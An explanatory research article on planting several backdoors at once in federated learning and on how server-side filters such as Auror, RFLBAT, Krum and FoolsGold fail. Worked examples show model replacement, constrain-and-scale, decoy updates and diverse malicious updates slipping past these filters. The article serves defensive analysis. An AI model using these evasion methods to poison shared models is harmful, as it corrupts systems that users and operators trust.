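# Multi-backdoor attacks on federated learning and the filters meant to stop them

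## Federated learning, backdoors and the filters that inspect updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Many clients, such as phones, hospitals or network sensors, each train a copy of a shared model on their own records and send a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for photos and typed text on mobile devices, which are good training data but which people may not want to upload.

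In federated learning, the server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check what they trained on. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular trigger. Many proposed defences have the server compare the clients' updates and discard the unusual ones. This is harder when several backdoors are planted at once, though how much harder depends on distinctions that researchers often blur.

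### One round of federated averaging

The usual rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still rank as the most widely used. Round $t$ goes like this:

1. The server picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current model parameters $w_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, which takes it to new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$.
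3. The client reports the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. This is its update.
4. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples the selected clients hold, so a client with more data gets more weight. Research on backdoors mostly drops this weighting and counts every client equally. The server cannot verify $n_k$, and *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out that a malicious client could claim an enormous dataset to increase its influence.

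The server does not need to hold any training examples for the four steps, but the updates still leak some information about them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that only records which words occur in a text, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual one. Most of the filters in this literature cannot run under that protocol because they need to compare individual updates. To filter updates without exposing them, Nguyen and colleagues built a version of their defence in which two servers, assumed not to collude, jointly run the filter on encrypted shares of each update.

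### The backdoor and the usual attacker

A trigger can be a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or something that occurs naturally. In the experiments in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the shared model classified green cars as birds, and a keyboard model completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The label that the attacker wants, such as bird for the green cars, is the target class. If $f(w, x)$ is the prediction of a model with parameters $w$ on input $x$, the attacker wants a model $w'$ for which $f(w', x)$ is the target class on every triggered input and equals $f(w, x)$ on all other inputs. Keeping the other predictions unchanged is as important as changing the triggered ones, because a visible drop in ordinary performance would reveal the attack.

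The standard threat model gives the attacker broad powers. Nguyen and colleagues let one adversary control any number of clients below half. The adversary chooses the data on those clients, controls their training and can alter the resulting updates before submitting them. It also knows which defence the server runs, but has no access to the server's computation or to honest clients. Other work assumes much smaller minorities, and in weaker threat models the attacker can only tamper with training data. Some minority assumption is hard to avoid when a filter defines a normal update by what most clients send.

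In these papers, "attacker" can mean either the adversary or one of the clients that the adversary controls. Forty malicious clients may serve one adversary with one backdoor, so "we increased the number of attackers" could mean that an experiment added malicious clients or that it added adversaries.

### The attacker's dilemma

If an attacker trains a client heavily on triggered examples, the backdoor is strong, but the update points in a different direction from the honest ones and a filter can detect it. With gentler training, the update blends in, but averaging removes the backdoor because honest clients outnumber malicious ones. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) call this the "adversarial dilemma" in *DeepSight*.

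Averaging greatly weakens a malicious update. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server shrank each update to a hundredth of its size before adding it to the shared model, and an attacker who only poisoned training data could not insert a backdoor in a single round. They overcame this with model replacement, in which the attacker multiplies its update by about as much as the server will later shrink it, so that the backdoored model survives averaging nearly intact. This works best late in training, when the honest updates largely cancel one another out. One malicious client in one round brought the shared model to almost 100% accuracy on the backdoor task, though the effect faded over later rounds. Over repeated rounds, an attacker using model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%.

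An update scaled up a hundredfold is easy to spot by its size, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues also proposed constrain-and-scale. During training, the attacker penalises its own model for deviating from normal on whatever quantity the filter measures, which weakens the backdoor somewhat. A simpler variant keeps the scaled update under a size limit. When the attacker controlled five of the 100 clients in a round, that variant reached 50% on the word-prediction backdoor while the malicious updates looked normal in size. The updates could stay that small partly because five clients shared the scaling that one would otherwise have had to do alone.

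Defenders responded by combining clipping with filtering. Clipping multiplies each update by $\min(1, S/\lVert \Delta_k \rVert)$, where $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the update's length and $S$ is a limit, so a client gains nothing by scaling its update beyond $S$. The filter removes updates that point in the wrong direction. Rieger and colleagues argue that this combination restores the attacker's dilemma, because the filter removes a strong backdoor, clipping shrinks an inflated one, and averaging dilutes what is left. FLAME, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, combines both measures with random noise added to the shared model. Without a defence, the constrain-and-scale attack reached 100% on word prediction, 81.9% on images and 100% on network-intrusion detection. FLAME reduced all three to 0%.

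There are therefore good defenses against the 2018 attack in its original form. But the dilemma depends on the empirical premise that an effective backdoor must make an update look different from honest ones.

### What an anomaly-based filter computes

An anomaly-based filter takes in the updates of one round, each a list of numbers as long as the model has parameters (about 2.7 million for the small image model in several of these experiments). It returns the updates that it accepts, or a weight for each. In between, it scores how unusual each update is beside the others. Two basic measures recur, the straight-line distance and the cosine distance:

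$$e_{ij} = \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert, \qquad c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the updates, so an attacker who scales its update does not change $c_{ij}$. Straight-line distance also depends on the updates' lengths.

ARIBA, from Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, makes a good worked example because it spells out each stage. Mi and colleagues thought that one length or one angle for a whole update was too coarse, and too easy for an attacker to train against. Their filter first subtracts the average update from every client's update, which brings out the differences. It then cuts each update into $m$ fragments, where a fragment holds the changes to one small block of weights in an image-processing layer.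 For fragment $j$ of client $i$, written $M_{i,j}$, it computes the Mahalanobis distance

$$d_{i,j} = \sqrt{(M_{i,j} - \bar M)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(M_{i,j} - \bar M)}$$

where $\bar M$ is the mean of all fragments and $\Sigma$ their covariance. This is distance from the mean in units of the usual spread, so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where fragments rarely vary. The server supplies a generous guess $\tilde k$ at the number of malicious clients. The filter flags the $\tilde k m$ most distant fragments, counts the flags against each client and discards the $\tilde k$ clients with the most. FedAvg then averages the rest.

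The mean and covariance come from the submitted updates, including malicious ones, so the attacker influences what the filter treats as normal. The filter also always removes $\tilde k$ clients, even in a round with no attack.

Honest clients often train on inconsistent data, although Mi and colleagues motivate the method by saying that their data are roughly consistent. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are effectively drawn at random from the same pool. McMahan and colleagues call the setting non-IID when the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss on all clients' data. They treat this as normal for federated learning, since each phone reflects one person's habits. A client with unusual data will send an unusual update even if it is honest.

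Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how strange honest updates can look. They took an image model that already had 91% accuracy, trained it for another 100 rounds with 100 honest clients, and tested the model that each client sent back. Of the 100 clients, 28 submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, which is chance level with ten classes. A server that rejected poor models would have rejected more than a quarter of its honest clients at some point, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected this to make the shared model worse. Rieger and colleagues add that the final model then works badly for clients with unusual data. Discarding honest updates also raises the malicious share of those that remain, so a filter that often mistakes honest updates for malicious ones can leave the attacker better off than no filter would.

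### Three things that go by the name of multiple attack

A multi-backdoor attack plants two or more backdoors in the same shared model during the same period. If different triggers lead to different target classes, it is also a multi-target attack. Papers use similar terms for three different arrangements.

In the simplest multi-backdoor attack, one adversary has several trigger-target pairs and may put them all in one update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a single malicious client on ten trigger sentences, each with its own final word. After one round, the shared model reached at least 90% on all ten, and its accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one percentage point. However, the attack required an update with a larger norm, which a filter can measure. The adversary may instead give each backdoor to a different group of clients, which causes particular trouble for filters that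 sort updates into a fixed number of groups. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 40 malicious clients out of 100 and up to eight backdoors. Since the total stayed at 40, the number of clients behind each backdoor fell from 40 to five as backdoors were added, so the results reflect both changes.

Attackers may also act independently. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), each malicious client acts alone, with its own trigger and target class. *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies the same situation under the name "multi-label backdoor attack" and assumes that no attacker knows the others' data, models or targets. Such attackers cannot divide up the work or avoid conflicts, so their backdoors may compete for the same model parameters and succeed less often, an effect known as interference.

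The split-trigger attack uses several malicious clients to plant one backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an adversary who cuts one trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. At test time, the adversary puts the whole trigger on the input. The attack has only one target class, so Li and colleagues group it with single-target attacks. Comparing it with an attack by a lone client changes both the number of malicious clients and whether the trigger is split. *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed backdoor attacks, tries to separate these two effects.

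### Four measurements

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to it. Inputs already in the target class are excluded because they can count as successes even when the attack fails. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried plain data poisoning with a pixel trigger and "bird" as the target, the attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the test images were birds. Several of these papers report "backdoor accuracy", which is close to ASR but does not always exclude inputs from the target class.

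Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs that the model gets right. It shows how much accuracy honest users lose to a defence, but it is nearly useless as a test for backdoors, as the ten sentences above demonstrate.

Detection rate is the share of malicious updates that the filter flags, and acceptance rate is the share that it lets into the shared model. The two add up to 100% if the filter either keeps or removes each update, but not necessarily if it only lowers the weight of suspicious updates, because a flagged update still gets in at reduced strength. Neither rate measures how many honest clients the filter wrongly rejects. Definitions also vary between papers. Nguyen and colleagues define "true positive rate" as the share of rejected updates that are malicious, which statisticians call precision, so a filter that catches only one of forty malicious updates can still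 score 100% if it rejects no honest ones.

One of their experiments shows how far these numbers can diverge. With 80 malicious clients among 200, the attacker varied the strength of the backdoor from client to client, so that no clear gap separated malicious updates from honest ones. The filter alone caught none of the malicious updates, and backdoor accuracy was 100%. With clipping and noise added, backdoor accuracy fell to 0%, though only 5.68% of the rejected updates were malicious. If all 200 clients took part, those figures imply that roughly 75 of the 80 malicious updates, or more than 90%, were accepted, so the filter contributed almost nothing to stopping the attack.

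A filter can also stop nearly every malicious update over a long run and still fail to prevent a backdoor, because model replacement needed only one accepted update in one round. A pooled detection rate is even riskier to rely on when there are several backdoors. If eight backdoors had five clients each, a filter that caught 35 of the 40 malicious updates would score 87.5%, but the five it missed could be all the updates behind one backdoor. In a multi-target test, a low ASR doesn't necessarily mean the filter worked, because interference between the backdoors can lower it with no filter running.

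## Why sorting updates into a fixed number of groups fails

Many anomaly-based filters sort the updates into groups, treat one group (usually the largest) as honest, and average only its members. This works well against a single attack, because updates that carry the same backdoor tend to resemble one another and end up in their own group. It works less well when there are more kinds of malicious updates than groups.

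The usual sorting method is K-means. The server chooses a number of clusters $K$, and the algorithm looks for the split with the smallest squared error

$$E = \sum_{g=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_g} \lVert \Delta_i - \mu_g \rVert^2$$

where $C_g$ is the set of updates in cluster $g$ and $\mu_g$ is their mean. K-means starts from $K$ guessed centres, assigns each update to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its updates, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns $K$ clusters however many natural groups there are. With $K = 2$, it will cut a perfectly honest set of updates in half if that is all it has to work with.

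### Auror

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, built an early filter of this kind. They worked with a close relative of federated learning, in which users train on their own data and send the server gradients with noise added for privacy. Their filter, Auror, doesn't cluster whole updates. It runs K-means with two clusters on one parameter at a time:

1. For each parameter, Auror splits the users' values into two clusters, using the first ten passes of training. If the two centres are further apart than a threshold $\alpha$, the parameter counts as "indicative". Auror ignores all the others.
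2. For each indicative parameter, any cluster that holds fewer than half of the users counts as suspicious.
3. Auror judges a user malicious if that user falls into suspicious clusters for more than half of the indicative parameters. The server drops those users and trains on the rest.

The threshold $\alpha$ partly makes up for K-means always returning two clusters. If honest users differ only slightly on some parameter, the two centres are close together and Auror ignores the split. If $\alpha$ is set well, Auror is therefore an exception to Nguyen and colleagues' claim that two-cluster filters always treat the smaller group as malicious, and so throw out many honest updates when there is no attack. But the right setting depends on the data. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs, and a server that never sees the clients' data would need another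 way to choose it.

In the digit experiments, 30 users held 2,000 images each, and between three and nine of them were malicious. The malicious users mislabelled one digit as another, for example 7 as 8. They added no trigger, so the attack was simpler than a backdoor. Without a defence, it succeeded 65% of the time on average with three malicious users and 96% with nine. Auror caught every malicious user on both datasets when they made up 10% to 30% of the total, and the resulting model lost at most three percentage points of accuracy.

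That is a good result, but in each experiment all the malicious users pursued the same goal. Shen and colleagues also considered attackers who try to evade the filter, either by using fewer malicious users or by poisoning less of each user's data. Both changes weakened the attack, which is an early version of the attacker's dilemma.

### The pigeonhole argument

By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. The FLAME paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, applies this to clustering. Suppose an adversary plants $b$ backdoors, each through its own group of clients. Together with the honest clients, that makes $b + 1$ groups. If the filter has $K$ clusters and $b \ge K$, at least two groups must share a cluster. A filter with two clusters therefore can't give each group its own cluster once there are two backdoors.

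Nguyen and colleagues conclude that any filter with a fixed number of clusters is inherently vulnerable, because the adversary can "likely" get at least one backdoored model into the same cluster as the honest ones. This is likely rather than certain because the pigeonhole principle guarantees only that two groups of models will share a cluster, and both groups could be malicious.

Suppose a server receives ten updates, each with only two parameters. Seven honest updates lie at $(0,0)$, two carrying backdoor A lie at $(10,0)$, and one carrying backdoor B lies at $(0,4)$. The server runs K-means with two clusters and keeps the larger one.

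There are three groups and two clusters, so one pair of groups has to share. If two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ updates, all the updates in each group are identical, and the groups are a distance $d$ apart, then putting them in one cluster adds a squared error of

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\, d^2$$

Joining B to the honest group increases the within-cluster sum of squares by $\frac{7 \cdot 1}{8} \cdot 16 = 14$. Joining A and B increases it by 77.3, and joining A to the honest group increases it by 155.6. K-means minimizes this sum, so it groups B with the honest updates. The filter then removes both A updates and accepts B.

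The filter even raises B's weight in the average slightly, from 10% to 12.5%, because B is now one of eight updates instead of one of ten. That weight is still small, and the example, which is about acceptance rates, doesn't show whether it would be enough to plant a working backdoor.

With three clusters, K-means would separate all three groups, and a server that kept only the largest cluster would remove both backdoors without losing any honest updates. But choosing three clusters requires knowing that this round contains two backdoors. If the server always used three, the adversary could plant a third backdoor. And in a round with no attack, K-means would still split the honest updates into three clusters, and the server would discard all but the largest.

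### When the argument fails

If B is at $(10,3)$ instead, it lies close to A. Joining A and B adds only 6 to the k-means objective, while joining B to the honest group adds 95.4. K-means therefore puts the two backdoors together, the server discards that cluster, and both attacks fail. The pigeonhole principle still applies, because there are still two backdoors and two clusters, but it doesn't help the attacker here.

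The filter also fails when B is much further from the honest group. At $(0,14)$, B is so far from everything else that K-means gives it its own cluster, and A passes the filter. The table gives the squared error of each possible split for the three positions of B.

| Groups sharing a cluster | B at (0,4) | B at (10,3) | B at (0,14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and B | **14** | 95.4 | 171.5 |
| A and B | 77.3 | **6** | 197.3 |
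| Honest and A | 155.6 | 155.6 | **155.6** |
| What the filter accepts besides the honest updates | B | nothing | A |

If B lies anywhere on the vertical axis, one of the two backdoors always gets through. The filter accepts B when B is less than about 13.3 from the honest group, and accepts A when B is farther away. It never groups A and B together, because the two backdoors push the model in perpendicular directions. So whether the attack works depends on where the malicious updates lie relative to one another as well as on how many backdoors there are.

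The argument depends on the number of distinguishable groups of updates, and the number of triggers is only a rough guide to that. In a footnote, Nguyen and colleagues treat two backdoors as independent if they use different triggers, but k-means sorts only the updates. Two different triggers could produce very similar updates, in which case they would behave like A and B in the second layout and count as one group.

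Honest clients can also form more than one group. If the two updates at $(10,0)$ in the first layout came from honest clients with unusual data, such as two hospitals whose patients are very different from the rest, k-means would still put B with the seven. The filter would then remove two honest clients and keep the only malicious one. With non-IID data, two clusters can therefore be too few even when there is only one backdoor.

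Group size also matters. When one group is much smaller than the other, the fraction in the formula is close to the size of the smaller group, so absorbing a single stray update adds much less to the K-means objective than absorbing twenty. If an adversary splits a fixed number of clients among more backdoors, each group is smaller and K-means absorbs it into the honest cluster more easily. But each backdoor then has fewer updates contributing to the server's average, so splitting the clients can either help or hurt the attack.

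### What two backdoors would do to Auror's vote

In the example, k-means on whole updates caught A. Auror instead clusters the same ten updates separately on each parameter. On the first parameter, the two A updates stand apart from the other eight. On the second, B stands apart from the other nine. If $\alpha$ is small enough that both parameters are indicative, A and B are each suspicious on one parameter out of two. Auror flags only updates that are suspicious on more than half of the indicative parameters, so it accepts all ten.

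Moving B next to A, to $(10,3)$, doesn't fully fix this. Auror removes B, which is suspicious on both parameters, but keeps A, which is still suspicious on only one.

The effect in the two-parameter example could also occur, less starkly, at a realistic scale. With nine malicious users, Shen and colleagues found 64 indicative parameters when the attack mislabelled 7 as 8 and 67 when it mislabelled 1 as 4, all in the network's last layer. If both attacks ran at once and each kept its own indicative parameters, with no overlap, there would be 131 in total. The users mislabelling 7 as 8 would be suspicious on 48.9% of them and escape, while those mislabelling 1 as 4 would be suspicious on 51.1% and get caught. With three attacks whose sets were equally large and did not overlap, each group would be suspicious on only a third of the parameters, and nobody would be removed.

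This result comes from a calculation based on Auror's rules, not an experiment. The sets would probably overlap, since training on one wrong label also changes the outputs for other digits, and overlap would help Auror. Each attack would also have fewer users if the total stayed at nine. Still, this problem differs from the one Nguyen and colleagues describe. Auror can separate each attack from the honest users on the parameters that the attack changes and still fail, because its voting rule relies on all the malicious users looking suspicious on the same parameters.

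### RFLBAT

RFLBAT, a later filter, compresses the updates before sorting them. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the updates vary most, describes each update by its position along a few of those directions, and then runs K-means on the compressed updates. Its designers say it places no limit on the number of malicious clients, makes no assumption about how data are distributed, and needs no information from outside the training process.

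A filter that places no limit on the number of malicious clients can still limit the number of groups. K-means needs the number of groups, $K$, before it can start. If the server fixes $K$ in advance, the pigeonhole argument applies to RFLBAT as it does to any other use of K-means. RFLBAT appears instead to estimate $K$ from the updates in each round, using the gap statistic. This compares the squared error at each $K$ with the error K-means would typically reach on randomly scattered points with no groups, and favours a $K$ at which the real error is unusually low by comparison. If so, an adversary has no preset number to exceed, and RFLBAT is not really a fixed-cluster filter, though people often discuss it alongside Auror because both use K-means.

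Estimating $K$ does not solve the problem. In the first layout of the example, putting all ten updates into one cluster gives a squared error of 174.4. Two clusters reduce this by 92%, to 14, and a third reduces it to zero. A server that looked for the point where the improvement levels off would reasonably stop at two clusters and let B in. Real honest updates also vary, so a small group near the honest cluster can look like ordinary variation. The estimate is least likely to reveal a quiet backdoor when the same round contains a much louder one.

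Compression can also hide a backdoor. If the server kept only the direction in which the ten updates vary most, that direction would run almost exactly along the line from the honest group to A, and B would end up about 0.2 from the honest updates instead of 4. Keeping two directions would avoid this here because the example has only two parameters. In general, $b$ backdoor groups and one honest group can spread out along as many as $b$ directions, so a server that keeps fewer than $b$ may lose the difference between one of the backdoors and the honest updates. But compression also removes a lot of irrelevant variation among honest clients, which makes the sorting easier when the important differences survive.

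*An adaptive robust defending algorithm against backdoor attacks in federated learning* (2023), a follow-up to RFLBAT by the same team, lists adaptive clustering among its keywords and also uses clipping. The attacks listed in its abstract vary the number of malicious clients and the share of poisoned data, and include a split-trigger attack, but the abstract does not list an attack with several backdoors at once. *RoPE* (Wang, Zhai and Xia, 2024) keeps the principal component analysis and separates malicious clients from honest ones with expectation–maximisation, a method that typically fits several overlapping distributions to the data. This method normally needs the number of distributions as an input, so switching to it does not by itself determine how many groups to look for.

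### Decoys can do the work of a second backdoor

Nguyen et al. and Rieger et al. each demonstrate this weakness with one backdoor and some decoys, not with two backdoors.

In the FLAME paper, the adversary has two groups of clients. One group plants a backdoor, and the other sends random models to confuse the filter. When Nguyen and colleagues ran K-means with two clusters, all the backdoored models ended up in the same cluster as the honest ones.

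Rieger and colleagues report a similar test in Appendix B of the DeepSight paper, where the shared model is meant to detect intrusions in network traffic from smart-home devices. The adversary had 25 malicious clients and used five of them as decoys that submitted random updates. K-means with two clusters then accepted the other 20 clients' poisoned models. The decoys did not have this effect on a density-based method, which needs no preset number of clusters.

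The third layout in the table shows how a few decoys can protect a larger group. Suppose there are 75 honest clients and the five decoys are identical. The 20 backdoored updates lie at distance $d$ from the honest ones, and the decoys lie at distance $R$ in a direction at right angles to the backdoor. K-means tries to minimize the sum of squared distances from updates to their cluster centers. Merging the backdoored updates with the honest group adds about $15.8\,d^2$ to this sum, while merging the decoys with the honest group adds about $4.7\,R^2$. Once $R$ is more than about 1.8 times $d$, the sum is lower when the decoys get their own cluster and the backdoored updates stay with the honest ones. Putting the decoys and the backdoored updates together adds even more at that distance. The adversary can easily put decoys that far away because they do not have to preserve the model's accuracy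 or plant a backdoor, and their purpose is to be removed in place of the backdoored updates.

The decoys leave the attack with 20% fewer updates, because five of the 25 clients contribute nothing to the backdoor. A second backdoor could provide the same distraction and might also succeed. But its updates would have to lie in a suitable place and, unlike random updates, their position is constrained by what the backdoor is meant to do.

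This experiment is good evidence that K-means with two clusters fails when malicious updates form two dissimilar groups, but weaker evidence about multi-backdoor attacks because it used only one backdoor. Rieger and colleagues also don't report the experiment's attack success rate or total number of clients, so it is unclear how much the 20 accepted models affected the shared model. Both demonstrations concern K-means as a sorting method and don't address Auror's threshold or its vote across parameters.

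An adversary may not need a separate group of decoys. FLAME's filter caught no malicious updates when the strength of a single backdoor varied from client to client. Rieger and colleagues got the same result with a similar attack on a simple filter that ran K-means on cosine distances.

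## How distance and similarity filters respond to several backdoors

Some filters score each update individually instead of sorting updates into groups, so an adversary can't defeat them just by adding more groups. Whether several backdoors help depends on what the filter penalises. Malicious clients that differ from one another do worse against Krum, which rejects updates with few close neighbours, but better against FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients that resemble one another.

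### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for systems with Byzantine clients, the distributed-computing term for participants that may send anything. They proved that if a server averages the updates, or combines them with any other fixed non-zero weights, a single malicious client can dictate the result. Selecting the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others is also vulnerable, because malicious clients can defeat this rule with decoys, much as they defeat K-means.

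Suppose each update is a single number and the server selects the one with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Seven honest updates lie at 0, two malicious ones at 100 and a third malicious one at 22. The total is 20,484 for each honest update and 15,556 for the one at 22, so the server selects the malicious update at 22. This happens because the two updates at 100 pull the mean of the whole set close to 22.

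Krum removes this weakness by ignoring the most distant updates. The server chooses $f$, the largest number of malicious clients it wants to tolerate among $n$. For each update $\Delta_i$, it finds the set $N_i$ of the $n-f-2$ closest other updates and computes the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

It then selects the update with the lowest score. With $n = 10$ and $f = 3$, each score covers five neighbours. The honest updates at 0 now score 0, and the malicious one at 22 scores 2,420. The decoys have no effect because no honest update counts them among its five nearest.

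Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum tolerates $f$ malicious clients out of $n$ if $2f + 2 < n$ and the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with little spread. The limit on spread is strict. With ten clients and $f = 3$, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about 11% of the gradient's length. Non-IID data also violate the assumption that honest updates share one distribution.

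Selecting one update wastes the work of the other clients, so Blanchard and colleagues also proposed running Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, until it has chosen $m$ updates to average. Their proof for this version needs $n - m > 2f + 2$. They left open whether a server could safely save computation by scoring the updates once and taking the $m$ best. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) tested essentially this single-scoring version as Multi-Krum, removing the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averaging the rest. With ten clients and $f = 3$, Multi-Krum averages seven updates, while the proof for the repeated version allows only one.

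### Why Krum favours malicious clients that agree

Suppose the server receives ten updates and uses $f = 3$. The seven honest updates lie at squared distance 1 from one another, and the three malicious ones lie at squared distance 2 from every honest one.

An honest update has six honest neighbours at squared distance 1, and its score sums the squared distances to five of them, giving 5. If the three malicious updates are identical, each has two neighbours at distance 0 and three honest neighbours at squared distance 2, for a score of 6. If they carry three different backdoors and also lie at squared distance 2 from one another, each scores 10. Moving them further apart wouldn't raise the score, because the five neighbours included in each score would then all be honest.

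Krum selects an honest update in both cases, and Multi-Krum removes all three malicious ones. Diversity among the malicious updates only widens the margin by which they lose, from 1 to 5. That margin matters when the malicious updates lie slightly closer to the honest ones. At a squared distance of 1.5 from the honest updates, three identical malicious updates each score 4.5, below the honest score of 5, so Krum selects one of them. Multi-Krum keeps all three and removes three honest updates, which raises the malicious share of the average from 30% to 43%. If the three malicious updates also lie at a squared distance of 1.5 from one another, they each score 7.5 and both filters reject them.

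In this layout, Krum selects one of the identical malicious updates whenever their squared distance from the honest ones is less than 1.67 times the squared distance between honest ones. For the diverse updates, the limit is 1. Papers differ slightly on how many neighbours to count. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), for example, uses a version of Krum that discards $f$ distant updates instead of $f + 1$. With six neighbours, the scores in the original example become 6, 8 and 12, and their order does not change.

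Adding a malicious client affects Krum differently from adding a backdoor. If a fourth malicious client replaces an honest one and sends the same update as the other three, each malicious update scores 4, even at squared distance 2 from the honest updates, and Krum selects one of them. Krum's guarantee does not cover this case, because four malicious clients exceed $f$. But if the four malicious updates are all different, each still scores 10 and Krum rejects them.

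Published work supports the part of this argument about identical updates. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that Krum can select a malicious gradient when all the malicious clients send the same one and the honest gradients stay a minimum distance apart. That attack aims to stop the model from learning rather than to plant a backdoor, but Krum's selection rule is the same in both cases. Fung and colleagues saw the effect in training. Multi-Krum did especially badly on non-IID data, where it removed honest clients because their updates varied more than the malicious ones.

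A single distance between the malicious and honest updates can fail to capture this. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies backdoors by $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest update, and argues that filters like Krum work better as $\delta$ grows. That is reasonable for one backdoor. But different backdoors partly cancel in the average, so in the original ten-update example $\delta$ is about 1.25 for the identical malicious updates and 0.95 for the diverse ones. Diversity makes the Krum scores worse for the attacker in that example, although $\delta$ alone would suggest that it helps.

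### FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues built FoolsGold to defend against sybils, which are multiple clients that one adversary creates or controls. They reasoned that because sybils share a goal, their updates would be more alike than those of honest clients, who each have their own data. FoolsGold works without an estimate of how many clients are malicious, and it withstood an attack in which 990 sybils with one goal joined ten honest clients.

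The server scores clients over the whole of training, because two sybils may send rather different updates in any one round:

1. For each client $i$, it adds up all the updates so far into a history $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories and records each client's closest match, $v_i = \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$. For neural networks, it compares only the final layer, and it can give more weight to the parameters that most influence predictions.
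3. If client $j$ has a closer match than client $i$ does, so that $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i / v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
4. It gives each client a preliminary weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$ and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It replaces each weight with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, cuts the result off at 0 and 1, and multiplies the client's update by it.

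The last step turns moderate differences in similarity into nearly all-or-nothing weights. With $\kappa = 1$, the setting in most of the experiments, and at least one client that resembles no other, a client gets no weight if its highest similarity to another client after pardoning is above about 0.62, and full weight if it is below about 0.38. Fung and colleagues found this step necessary against the 990 sybils, whose many small weights could otherwise add up.

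The ten updates from the Krum example give the opposite result here. If they are from the first round, each history is a single update. If the honest updates also have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another and to the malicious ones, the squared distances imply a cosine similarity of 1/3 between the different malicious updates in the original layout and 1/4 in the closer one. Both are low enough for full weight.

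| Malicious updates | Squared distance to honest updates | Krum score (honest: 5) | Multi-Krum removes | FoolsGold weight for malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical | 2 | 6 | the malicious updates | 0 |
| Three different | 2 | 10 | the malicious updates | 1 |
| Three identical | 1.5 | 4.5 | three honest updates | 0 |
| Three different | 1.5 | 7.5 | the malicious updates | 1 |

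When each of the three malicious clients tries to insert a different backdoor, FoolsGold gives all ten clients full weight and so provides no protection. However, with only one client behind it, each backdoor may not survive averaging.

The effectiveness of both filters depends on how the adversary distributes the backdoors among clients. If every malicious client trained on all three backdoors, their updates would look alike again, which would help them evade Krum but make them easier for FoolsGold to detect. A split-trigger attack falls between this case and giving each client a separate backdoor, because its clients share a target class but train on different pieces of the trigger.

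An adversary with one backdoor can also make its clients look different from one another. Fung and colleagues gave two sybils noise that cancelled out when the server added their updates. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but its success rate fell to nearly zero when FoolsGold compared only the most influential 10% or fewer. At 1%, ordinary accuracy began to fall because honest clients started to look like sybils.

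### Honest clients that look alike

Two hospitals with similar patients could easily have update histories with a cosine similarity of 0.7. FoolsGold would give both of them zero weight if there were no closer matches, and the shared model would learn nothing from either.

Pardoning helps an honest client only when the clients it resembles are even more similar to one another. Suppose an honest client has a similarity of 0.6 to a group of sybils, and the sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to one another. Without pardoning, the honest client's weight would be about 0.09. Pardoning reduces its similarity to the sybils from 0.6 to 0.38, which raises its weight to 0.99. For the two hospitals, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are equal, so pardoning changes nothing.

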